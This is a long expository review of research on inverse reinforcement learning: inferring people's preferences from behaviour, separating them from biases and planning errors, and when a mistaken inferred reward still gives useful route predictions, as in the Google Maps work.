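In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assume that the analyst knows a driver's reward function, which is usually the unknown, and try to infer what the driver tends to overlook.

In their model, a driver decides before setting off which objects to keep in mind, and then plans as if nothing else existed. The probability of keeping a set of objects C in mind is

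π(C | s) ∝ exp(V(s, C) − number of objects in C + bias(C))

where V(s, C) is what the driver would really earn by following the simplified plan. A sensible driver ignores a parked car that isn't in the way, because thinking about it has a cost and no benefit. The bias term covers habits of attention, such as those of someone who learned to drive in southern California and doesn't look out for ice.

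Banerjee and colleagues tested this on a small grid where reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty but makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time. They simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases, recorded 125 trips by each, and tried to recover the biases. This worked well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars, because the penalty for overlooking a parked car can be so large that most drivers notice it whatever their biases. If ignoring one would lose 100 points, a driver with a bias of 30 towards ignoring it drives just like an unbiased driver.

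The next test was whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver who overlooks ice. The analyst knew the true rewards for the goal, the cones and the parked cars. To account for the driver's odd route, the analyst could add a bonus for driving on ice or on ice between cones, and adjust the discount rate and the amount of randomness. The best fit to 100 trips was still poor. The fitted driver was more erratic than the real one and sometimes missed the goal. It also favoured one of two icy patches between the cones, while the real driver crossed both about equally often.

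Banerjee and colleagues take this as a case in which inferring rewards isn't enough to capture the behaviour. But they tried only a small family of rewards on one map, and a more flexible reward would fit much better. Under the maximal causal entropy model with α = 1, setting

R(s, a) = ln π(a | s)

reproduces any policy that gives every action some chance. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the term for future value is ln 1 = 0 and only the immediate reward affects the choice. A driver who turns onto a patch of ice 30% of the time simply gets a reward of ln 0.3, or −1.2, for doing so. This would match how often the driver takes each action on each square. It might not reproduce whole trips, because the simulated driver decides only once what to notice, so later turns depend on earlier ones.

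A reward like this only lists the driver's habits on one map, so it is no help on a new map where the ice lies next to parked cars. An analyst who knows that the driver overlooks ice can predict a crash there. The better argument for modelling attention is therefore that a model of attention still applies in new situations.

The final experiment used ten real traffic scenes released by the self-driving car company Waymo. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, but a trained program drove the car under study, planning as if only one other vehicle existed. Banerjee and colleagues gave 215 simulated drivers different tendencies to notice vehicles according to their direction and relative motion. About 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver was enough to recover these tendencies reliably. Because the subjects were simulated, the experiment doesn't show what real people overlook.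 Banerjee and colleagues list tests on human behaviour as an important next step.

### How far ahead people look

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used records of real people. In one dataset, 52 participants made 5,803 attempts to cross busy roads in a simulator. In another, 47 made 4,089 attempts to overtake traffic on a simulated highway.

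Kim and colleagues start from adversarial IRL, in which a classifier learns to tell a participant's actions from those of a simulated player. The classifier supplies a reward, which the player learns to earn by acting more like the participant. The standard version assumes people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim and colleagues instead train four players on the same reward, each adding up rewards over a different number of steps, from 2 to 10 for the pedestrians and from 12 to 24 for the drivers. A separate program then learns how to mix the four in each situation, so the model allows for a participant looking further ahead at some moments than at others.

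The researchers tested the methods on maps and traffic not used in training. The table shows how often participants took the action that each method predicted as most likely.

| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One of the four depths on its own | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Four depths, with one mix for each attempt | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Four depths, with a mix for each situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
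| Copying actions directly, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary within an attempt added about 3 percentage points in the crossing task and 4 in the overtaking task. A single limited depth beat the standard method by about 6 points in the crossing task and 2.5 in the overtaking task. Using four depths, with one mix for each attempt, added only a further 0.7 and 2.1 points. The simulated pedestrians also behaved more realistically. The standard method made them stand still too rarely, by 15.5 percentage points, and the new method cut this gap to 4.9 points.

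These gains are measured against a weak baseline. In the overtaking trips used for testing, participants did nothing on 79.4% of time steps, so always guessing "do nothing" would have been right as often as the best method in the table. The new method's log score averaged about −1.5 per action in the overtaking task and −1.6 in the crossing task, and giving all five possible actions equal probability would score −1.6. The standard method did far worse, at −4.4 and −15.7, because it gave almost no probability to some actions that people took.

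The most important result for preference elicitation is that prediction improved considerably while the inferred rewards changed only a little. For the average participant, the rewards from the new and standard methods had a correlation of 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the overtaking task. Rewards from two training runs of the same method had correlations between 0.80 and 0.88. The standard method may already have inferred the rewards roughly correctly, or both methods may share the same mistake.

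Kim and colleagues treat the inferred reward as a description of a participant within a single task. They don't claim that it is the true reward, and they don't apply it to other environments. Still, it does more than copy the behaviour. In the crossing task, it favoured walking forward over standing still in all ten kinds of situation they examined, although participants stood still more often in six of them. This fits the idea that people want to cross and wait because of the cars.

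It is also unclear whether the method measures foresight. Each simulated player counts rewards for a few steps and then uses a learned estimate of all later rewards. If that estimate were perfect, the players would receive the same training signal on average, whatever their depth. The inferred depth therefore depends partly on errors in the estimates, and Kim and colleagues call it a proxy for foresight.

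They compared this proxy with questionnaires. Pedestrians whose inferred foresight varied more between situations reported less anxiety (correlation −0.30), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for their task score. Drivers who rated themselves as more impulsive changed their foresight more when a vehicle was close ahead (correlation 0.42 after the same adjustment), but the measure of this change varied a lot between training runs. The questionnaires give some independent evidence about the bias, but none about the reward.

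### People who are still learning

All of these models assume that a person chooses in the same way throughout the record. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its example is someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. A recommendation system has to infer what she likes while she is still finding out for herself.

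In their weaker model, she only has to choose well eventually. Her regret is the total reward she would have earned by always picking the best option, minus the total she did earn. She is a "no-regret" learner if her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. A system can then do almost as well as she does by recommending whatever she chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total loss is at most her total regret plus 1, because it makes the same choices as her, one step later.

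But the system can't in general learn more than her favourite. As with the driver who always takes the best road, many rankings of the other options fit the record, however long it is.

The stronger model is a Boltzmann-rational learner, who chooses according to her current estimates of the rewards and whose estimates approach the truth. The system can count her choices and take logarithms, as it would if she had known her tastes from the start. Suppose her true reward for a thriller is 2 higher than for a comedy, with β = 1, but she chooses evenly on the first 50 evenings and then picks thrillers 88% of the time. After 100 evenings she has watched 69 thrillers, so the inferred gap is ln(69/31), or 0.8. After 1,000 evenings it is about 1.8, because her early experiments make up a smaller share of the record.

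Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works for any number of options and in problems with many states. If her own total error after T choices grows no faster than √T, the system's total error grows at about the same rate, so its average error shrinks to zero. The bound is much looser for options she seldom picks. If she watches a documentary one evening in a thousand, the bound includes a factor of at least 1,000. The theorem also assumes that the system has the correct value of β and that she eventually learns what she likes. It doesn't cover someone who gives up on documentaries after one bad film and never finds out that she would love most of them.

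Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested none of this on human data. They also point out that the Boltzmann model doesn't represent limited thinking ability, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person has to estimate every value correctly. How much an observer can infer depends heavily on the assumed pattern of mistakes. From a no-regret learner's record, an observer can infer only the favourite option, while a Boltzmann learner's record also allows them to infer the strength of every preference.

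### Bias or preference?

Adding a bias to the model gives the analyst another unknown quantity to estimate. In the doughnut example, the analyst assumed k = 1 and inferred from the walk that the café's later benefit was between about 2 and 20. The range would be about 2 to 8 if k were 0.5, and about 2 to 47 if k were 2. Suppose a taxi could take her straight to the café at a cost equal to 15. The taxi is never worth taking if k is 0.5, but may be well worth it if k is 2. The analyst can't determine from the walk which value of k is right.

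When records are short, the missing information comes largely from the prior. The 59% probability that the walker prefers the café rises if the analyst initially considers it less likely that she chooses at random. A different prior could therefore turn a weak conclusion into a strong one without any new observations.

Biases are also easy to confuse with preferences because, as with the parking fines, two quite different people can leave nearly the same record. The method of Banerjee and colleagues assumes the reward is known, so it would wrongly infer that a driver who enjoys sliding on ice had overlooked it. Ordinary IRL assumes unlimited attention, so it would wrongly infer that a driver who overlooked the ice wanted to slide. A driving assistant should warn someone who hasn't seen the ice, but someone who is sliding for fun doesn't need to be told it is there.

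Those who favour explicit models can fairly reply that leaving a bias out is an assumption too. An analyst who ignores temptation has in effect set k to zero with complete confidence. Evans and colleagues prefer to give each of several explanations a probability, so that a planner can see when the record is ambiguous. More varied records can then narrow down the explanations. If the walker goes past the doughnuts when she is in a hurry, or goes straight to the café from a street with no doughnut shop, the analyst learns something about both her temptation and her tastes. Banerjee and colleagues suggest inferring rewards and attention together as a next step. Other researchers have tried to learn people's biases from data without specifying them in advance.

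None of these five works checked an inferred reward against preferences that real people had made known in some other way. Evans and colleagues compared their model with onlookers' opinions about a fictional person, and they call for a better standard. Chan and colleagues and Banerjee and colleagues used simulated people whose rewards they had chosen. Kim and colleagues came closest, since their participants played for points under a known scoring rule, and the pedestrians could earn a bonus of up to about $3.60. But their main results don't use the scoring rule to judge the inferred reward, and the rule would be an imperfect measure of what players wanted, because a player may also be bored or enjoy taking risks.

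Chan and colleagues explain why it is hard to find a better standard for judging inferred preferences. Researchers could ask people what they want, but the answers may also be biased, and anyone who misunderstands those biases will misjudge which inferences were correct. It is easier to test whether a model has the bias right. Kim and colleagues propose putting participants under time pressure, which should make them plan less far ahead, and checking whether the inferred planning depth falls. If the inferred reward also changed, the model might be wrong, since a shorter deadline shouldn't alter how much someone minds being hit by a car.

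## Whether behaviour alone can separate what people want from their mistakes

Researchers who model human error choose in advance which mistakes a person might make. A more ambitious system would work without such a list and infer both what a person wants and what mistakes she makes from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of behaviour isn't enough to separate the two. They also argue that adding a preference for simple explanations wouldn't solve the problem.

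### Two unknowns in one equation

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever process turns her reward function into a policy π, including all her biases:

p(R) = π

An analyst who knows a person's policy π exactly has nothing more to learn by watching them. A planner and a reward function are compatible with π if together they produce it. Every possible reward function is compatible with π when paired with some planner, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π.

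Even when an analyst has the right model of how a person chooses actions, her behaviour may fit several accounts of what she wants, a problem called partial identifiability. Observing her in other environments can often reduce this ambiguity. It may not separate what she wants from her mistakes, though, because a wrong model of how she chooses can also reproduce whatever she does in each new environment.

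Suppose a poker player can call or fold. On average, calling wins money with a strong hand and loses money with a weak one. She calls with both, and each row of the table gives an explanation that fits those choices perfectly.

| Her planner | Her reward function | How to play well by that reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Plays strong hands well but overrates weak ones | Winning money | Call with the strong hand, fold the weak one |
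| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Call with both |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Fold both |
| Treats any reward function as the first planner treats its negative | Losing money | Fold the strong hand, call with the weak one |
| Calls whatever the reward function is | 0 for everything | Any way at all |

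The first four reward functions recommend the four possible ways to play the two hands, so an assistant who took over her cards would not know how to play them. If we ignore ties and the size of rewards, these four are the only reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four ways of playing to each reward function, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners and 4 × 256 = 1,024 pairs of a planner and a reward function. Her behaviour rules out three quarters of the pairs, but leaves 64 for each reward function. An analyst who started by treating all planners and all reward functions as equally likely would still give each reward function a probability of 25%.

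### Why simplicity may not help

Most of these explanations look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for the policy. A few more instructions, such as "give 1 if this is what the policy does", turn a program for the policy into one for the greedy pair. The same is true for the anti-greedy pair and the pair with a reward of zero. The shortest programs for these three pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest compatible pair. The pair in which she wants to lose money differs from the sensible one by two minus signs.

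This depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the program for the sensible pair is one character long and all other programs are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the basic operations to be short.

But under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a program's probability, so a pair that needs 20 more bits starts out about a million times less likely. If the sensible pair were the shortest way to generate the player's behaviour, the greedy pair would be that program plus extra instructions, and so would be less probable. The argument therefore works only if the sensible pair is also well above the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and support this with informal arguments.

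One of these arguments is that a sensible account of someone's biases must contain a lot of detail. In experiments on anchoring, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is for a given person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument is weaker than it looks, because any program that predicts what that person pays must contain most of the same detail.

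Their better argument is that the sensible pair must also specify which effects are mistakes, and people disagree about this. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and some participants in a study of risky choices changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. If behaviour doesn't determine these judgements, including them takes an unknown number of extra bits.

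Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the pair with zero reward, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that used one of them in half of situations and another in the rest. In a note on an earlier essay by Armstrong, Rohin Shah finds the proof suggestive but cautions that it doesn't clearly extend to the ways machine-learning researchers penalise complexity.

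### Looking inside the player's head

If behaviour can't separate the pairs, perhaps the process behind it can. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a full house, and her opponent Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two reward functions that are exact opposites within this hand. She may want money and have judged her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged her chances from his confidence.

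If Alice were a computer program, her code might separate what she wants from her mistakes. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. However, this works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

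To find out what Alice wants, most people would watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work, but they point out that judging her this way already assumes a great deal about how people pursue their goals.

### What people assume about one another

People often agree about what someone wants and where she went wrong. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, to agree, people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

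The essay *Normative assumptions* defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy. Each pair combines a reward function, which represents what a person wants, with a planner, which turns it into behaviour. In Bayesian terms, the assumption changes the prior. No observation of the person can confirm it, so it is part of the definition of what the person wants.

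The essay's example is regret. Someone receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance, and says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. If we assume that expressions of regret reveal what people want, it follows that she prefers the sword. Without that assumption, she may simply like saying those words on those occasions.

She could still be irrational, because a thoroughly irrational person who wanted the sword and meant to hide that wish would fail to lie and say the same thing. But suppose she can also act to make the sword more likely, and does so repeatedly. The simplest explanation is then that she is rational and wants the sword, so a preference for simplicity becomes useful once a normative assumption connects her words to her wishes.

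The assumption about regret is only roughly right. Someone given a phone by a beloved but formal relative may hide her disappointment when thanking them. A system that relied on regret alone might also just try to minimise regret.

Researchers disagree about how many such assumptions a machine would need. One reader of Armstrong's earlier essay thought that a few obvious facts would help a great deal. For example, if a man picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, we can discard the reward functions on which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that each such fact removes some reward functions but leaves a vast number of wrong ones, many of them simpler than the right one. Removing them all this way would in effect mean writing out the right reward function by hand.

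A general rule can reveal more about an agent's reward function than a list of facts can. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a rule that searches an agent's code for one part that scores outcomes and another that chooses actions by those scores, then returns the first part as the reward function. This short rule can extract a reward function far more complex than itself. It would not find these parts in a human brain, so a rule for humans would have to be more elaborate, but according to the essay there is no reason it must be as complex as human values.

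*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for teaching a machine to separate preferences from biases. In the optimistic one, programmers label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", and the machine generalises from them. It can then use novels and psychology papers as evidence about what people want, rather than treating them only as more behaviour to predict. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases depend on so many of the same brain processes that a few labels can't separate them. Armstrong argues that anchoring, for example, is formally very similar to a taste. The machine would then need to understand preferences before it could learn about them from books. Copying the human ability to infer other people's mental states might not avoid this problem, because someone would have to identify that ability among everything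 else the brain does.

In a reply to Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. People tend to give less weight to the future in their actions than in their stated preferences, so a difference between the two may indicate a bias. The comparison could reduce how many labels are needed, but it only works if people's underlying preferences stay the same when they switch from acting to judging.

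*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is more optimistic, because people hold many of their values as a way to serve other values. Someone who wants a flu vaccination usually wants it to avoid flu. A machine that knew a few basic values could therefore infer many more, including how people would feel about disasters that nobody has yet mentioned. This makes values easier to learn, but it relies on the normative assumption that people value things as means to their ends. A machine that assumed the usual reason for vaccination would be wrong about a nurse who gets vaccinated only because her hospital requires it.

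### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a few such assumptions would help. They worried that researchers who chose a bias by hand might choose the wrong one. Suppose a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An analyst who attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and an assistant might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

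Their system used a neural network as the planner and tried to learn it from demonstrations. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This wasn't enough, because the system could still infer that an optimal demonstrator was minimising the negative of her reward function. They therefore added one of two further assumptions. In one method, the system was given the demonstrator's reward function in some of the tasks, and learned her biases there before inferring her rewards in the others. In the other, they assumed she was close to optimal, so they started with a network trained to plan optimally and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

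Shah and colleagues tested both methods on random 14 × 14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. They simulated six demonstrators: an optimal one, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, and two hyperbolic discounters, one naïve and one sophisticated. Each also had a noisy version that made random mistakes. The researchers then planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned. The table shows the average results for the six demonstrators without noise and for the six noisy versions.

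| Method | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming an optimal demonstrator | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assuming a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, learning the bias from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, learning the bias from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network, learning the bias with neither aid | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
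| Exact planning, with no learning of biases | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming either standard model. But neural networks plan only approximately, which reduced the reward. With an optimal demonstrator, exact planning obtained 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with about 87% for the methods that learned the bias. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, and that for the foreseeable future systems will need a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known biases.

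The full results favour learning more than this conclusion suggests. Exact planning did better only when the demonstrators made no random mistakes. When they did make them, it earned about half as much, and both methods that used an extra assumption did far better. Real people make random mistakes as well as having biases, although an exact planner designed for noise might have done as well as those two methods.

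In the same experiments, the wrong rewards could give better predictions, as with the person who did boring work for 99 days. Shah and colleagues kept the rewards but moved the walls, then tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's next action. When the demonstrator was optimal, the network that learned with neither aid predicted best, getting 72.4% of actions right, yet the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. The exact planner inferred the best rewards but predicted worst, getting 25.7% right. Several actions were often equally good, which lowered every method's accuracy.

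Later work still uses tasks with known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* accepts that behaviour can't identify rewards without assumptions about how people plan. It describes studies that measured people's consistency, or their beliefs about the dynamics, in tasks where the researchers knew the reward function. In one driving study, the researchers estimated a person's skill by treating collisions with obstacles as undesirable. But someone has to decide what the person wants in these tasks, and if a driver knocked over cones for fun, the researchers would mistake that for a lack of skill.

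*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) models users with confirmation bias, whose conclusions stay distorted however much evidence they see. It proves that an observer can separate this bias from the user's preferences after a series of interventions whose reward is known to be zero, much as Shah and colleagues' system was given the rewards for some tasks. The proof also requires the user's bias to have the form that the model assumes.

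### The smoker who would never stop

An example from Steinhardt and Evans raises the same doubt about behaviour without relying on Armstrong and Mindermann's formalism. Bob is a long-term smoker who would carry on even if a treatment worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the health risks, or believe he would start again whatever happened. A system that concludes he values smoking will predict his behaviour well in many different situations, but most people wouldn't want an assistant to keep offering him cigarettes.

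Steinhardt and Evans stress that the question is what Bob himself values, and that they aren't arguing for imposing someone else's values on him. They argue that standard IRL wouldn't find the answer even with data from an unlimited number of random hypothetical situations. People answer the question using what they know about addiction, but Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone could easily write this knowledge down as a formal assumption.

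Bob's other actions may not settle the question. Suppose he throws his cigarettes away every Sunday night and buys more on Monday. He may want to stop smoking, in which case Monday's purchase is a lapse. Or he may enjoy smoking, and on Sundays he gives in to guilt after lunch with disapproving relatives. Both explanations fit what he does on both days, so an analyst who prefers the first is assuming that Sunday's choice better expresses Bob's values.

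Many people would defend that assumption by saying Bob has thought harder on Sunday. Steinhardt and Evans report that various authors treat choices made after enough reflection as a reliable sign of someone's true values. Reflection might mean taking time, consulting experts, or trying each option before deciding. If these authors are right, a system could learn people's values by predicting what people would choose after reflection, without having to explain everything they do.

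This is also a normative assumption, but a more attractive one than assuming that every choice is rational. It fits how people treat their own important decisions, and it gives Bob a say in which of his choices count. But someone must decide how much reflection is enough and what information to provide. The participants who changed their minds about risky choices did so after researchers argued for one answer, so the conclusions people reach may depend on which arguments they hear. Steinhardt and Evans add that turning the idea into a practical and safe algorithm remains difficult.

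*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more general objection. Following the philosopher David Hume, it argues that no number of facts about what people did can establish what ought to be done. Assuming a framework, such as a reward function, and using data only to fill in the numbers doesn't avoid the problem, because the framework is itself a judgement about values. This is true, but a human assistant makes similar judgements. The objection is therefore a reason to state the assumptions openly, so that the people they affect can reject them, rather than to abandon the attempt.

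### Choice and welfare

A system that knew what someone prefers might still not know what is good for her. Steinhardt and Evans refer readers to Hausman's *Preference, Value, Choice and Welfare*, a book on how preferences relate to economic theory and well-being.

It is reasonable to treat choices as evidence of welfare, because people usually know more about their own lives than an observer does, and bearing the consequences of bad choices gives them a reason to correct their mistakes. Someone who has bought the same shoes for ten years has probably found that they suit her. An observer who ignored her choices would have to rely on a theory of what is good for her, which could also be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves say that the economists' method of inferring preferences from choices is often an acceptable approximation.

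But the quality of this evidence depends on the conditions in which people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail. People also form some preferences only when they have to choose, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives this as one reason to doubt that preferences adequately represent values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the habit of treating preferences and values as the same to assumptions that AI developers adopted from economics.

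Some choices express no preference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that when a choice is hard because neither option is better overall, behaviour can't reveal the values behind it. In the paper's example, someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona. Suppose she likes free breakfast, but would choose each city half the time whether or not the Barcelona hotel included it, because breakfast doesn't make the cities any easier to compare. An analyst using the Boltzmann-rational model would wrongly infer that the cities are equally good and that breakfast is worth nothing to her.

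People also choose things for the sake of others. A nurse may take an extra night shift so that a colleague can go to a funeral. She knows what the shift involves and isn't making a mistake, so an analyst would be right to infer that she preferred to take it. But a scheduling system that treated her choice as evidence that night shifts are good for her would give her more of them.

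## When a wrong reward still gives good decisions, and when it does not

IRL can be useful for forecasting, as it is for imitation, without recovering a person's true preferences. A traffic forecaster only needs to know which roads people will take, so an inferred reward function is good enough if it reproduces their behaviour. The forecaster doesn't need to separate what people want from the mistakes they make, because a good forecast has to include those mistakes.

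### A driver who doesn't know the shortcut

Suppose a driver has two ways to get to work. The main road takes 30 minutes and a shortcut takes 20, but she doesn't know about the shortcut. She takes the main road on 99% of mornings. On the other 1% she misses her turn, ends up on the shortcut by accident and doesn't notice that she has saved time. An analyst assumes that she knows both routes and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.2 per minute. The inferred gap in favour of the main road is

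ln(0.99 / 0.01) / 0.2 ≈ 23 minutes

The shortcut must therefore be as bad to her as 53 minutes on the main road. It takes only 20 minutes, so the analyst infers that her dislike of it is equivalent to another 33 minutes on the main road.

This inference passes the usual tests. With the inferred reward function, the model predicts the main road on 99% of mornings, and no model could give her record a higher likelihood. With her true reward function, which counts only minutes, the same model gives the main road a probability of 12%. An analyst who chose between the two reward functions by their predictions would discard the true one, as in the example of the person who did dull work for 99 days.

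Then the main road closes for repairs, and a temporary detour takes 45 minutes. The system has no record of how she feels about the detour, so it counts only the minutes. It compares 45 with 53 and sends her on the detour, which wastes 25 minutes. A planner that ignored her habits and chose the fastest open road would have saved her that time. Yet the inferred reward still predicts her behaviour fairly well. It gives the detour a probability of 83%, and without the system she would have followed the detour signs, because she still doesn't know about the shortcut.

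### Taxi drivers and Google Maps

The best evidence that a reward can be useful without being true comes from route prediction. Ziebart and colleagues took their Pittsburgh taxi trips from more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns, and learned the weight of each feature from a fifth of the usable trips. On 53% of the remaining 7,403 trips, the route predicted by the entropy model matched at least 90% of the route the driver took, compared with 43% when predicting the fastest route.

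*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the same data to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination itself from the part of the trip already driven. Such predictions could let a car warn its driver about traffic ahead without asking where she is going. The warning is useful whether she takes that road because she likes it or because she knows no other.

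Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied IRL to a worldwide road network with 200 million states. They trained the model on 110 million routes and tested it on another 10 million, all from a single two-week period. The reward function had 360 million parameters, most of which each adjusted the reward of a single stretch of road.

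The Google study's main measure was how often the suggested route exactly matched the one the driver took. For cars worldwide, this rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9% over a system that used travel times and hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A measure of partial overlap between the routes rose less, from 69% to 72%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which lacked worldwide data, the relative gain in exact matches was 24.1%. These figures apply to fairly orderly trips, since both the taxi study and the Google study discarded noisy recordings and trips that went in loops.

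As in the taxi study, the choice of behavioural model made little difference to these predictions. In the nine cities where Barnes and colleagues compared methods, their largest reward function matched 49.9% of car routes under the Boltzmann model and 50.1% under the entropy model. Their own model, which assumes that drivers weigh up many paths over the next few stretches of road and then follow a single best path, matched 50.3%. A forecaster who uses the wrong behavioural model therefore loses little accuracy. Making the reward function more flexible helped much more. Under the Boltzmann model, the simplest reward function matched 45.2% of routes, almost five percentage points less than the largest.

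Some of the model's largest rewards clearly didn't represent preferences. In Nottingham, Google's map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is almost never closed. The old system sent people on a long detour, but drivers used the gated road anyway. The new model learned to recommend it by giving that stretch a large positive reward. The reward was wrong as a description of what drivers like, but it made up for the error in the map and gave them a better route.

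In Spokane, the model gave a large negative reward to a stretch that the map wrongly showed as open to cars. Barnes and colleagues found this example by looking for the largest such adjustments in the region. They acknowledge that their system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users prefer.

Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, reported that the model had improved routes in live experiments with users, but didn't say how many of Google's routes relied on it. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust, in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still called it the largest published real-world application of IRL they knew of.

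The gain is measured by agreement with drivers, who can be wrong, though Rawat and Rust, like Barnes and colleagues, describe it as an improvement in route quality. A system that told the commuter about the shortcut would match 1% of her trips, compared with 99% for one that always sent her down the main road.

The drivers in Google's data were also using the app for directions. If the old system never suggested a certain road, people who followed its directions didn't try that road, and the new model may have wrongly inferred that they disliked it. The live experiments are better evidence of quality, though Barnes gives examples from them but no figures for time saved or user satisfaction.

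### Why a false reward can keep working

A false reward predicts behaviour well as long as whatever it stands in for stays the same. The commuter's supposed dislike of the shortcut stands in for her not knowing about it. Until she learns about it, the supposed dislike will also help predict her trips to the gym or the airport, because she won't use the shortcut for those either.

A forecaster with no interest in preferences might still want a reward function, because the same function can be used to plan routes to every destination. A system that stored behaviour directly would need a separate set of turns for each of Google's 200 million possible destinations.

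Route planning also avoids much of the trouble caused by partial identifiability. Google's planner doesn't discount, and each turn leads where it should. Potential shaping therefore adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, and over a trip from s₀ to the destination d these additions come to

Φ(d) − Φ(s₀)

This is the same for every route between those two places. Two reward functions that differ only by shaping therefore agree on the best route to any destination, including destinations that never appeared in the data. Changing the starting point is harmless even when rewards are discounted and outcomes are uncertain. Skalse and Abate point out that if two reward functions rank all policies the same way from one set of starting points, they also rank them the same way from any other.

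The planner's options must also be similar to the ones people already choose among. If it suggests routes that many drivers use, the data contain plenty of evidence about those routes, and a serious mistake would show up as a poor match to the data. A false reward is therefore fairly safe when the system handles familiar situations, the world works as before, and the system doesn't search far beyond what people already do.

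### When the roads change

The commuter's road closure is a mild change because it doesn't affect how the other routes compare with each other. It would have been safe if the behavioural model had been right about her. The system failed because it had compared the shortcut with the main road using a false assumption about what she knew.

Skalse and Abate proved that even the right model can't guarantee good decisions if the transition dynamics or the discount rate changes. Suppose the city builds a new bridge. Nobody has driven over it, so the old record is compatible with any reward for crossing. An analyst can assume that people will feel about it as they feel about other bridges, but that assumption doesn't come from the record.

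Hong and colleagues explain that people accept this risk and infer rewards because they don't know in advance where the system will have to work. If it only had to work where the person had already acted, it could copy her policy and ignore her reward function. But some environments amplify even small errors in the reward, so Hong and colleagues conclude that nobody can limit the loss in performance without knowing something about the new environment.

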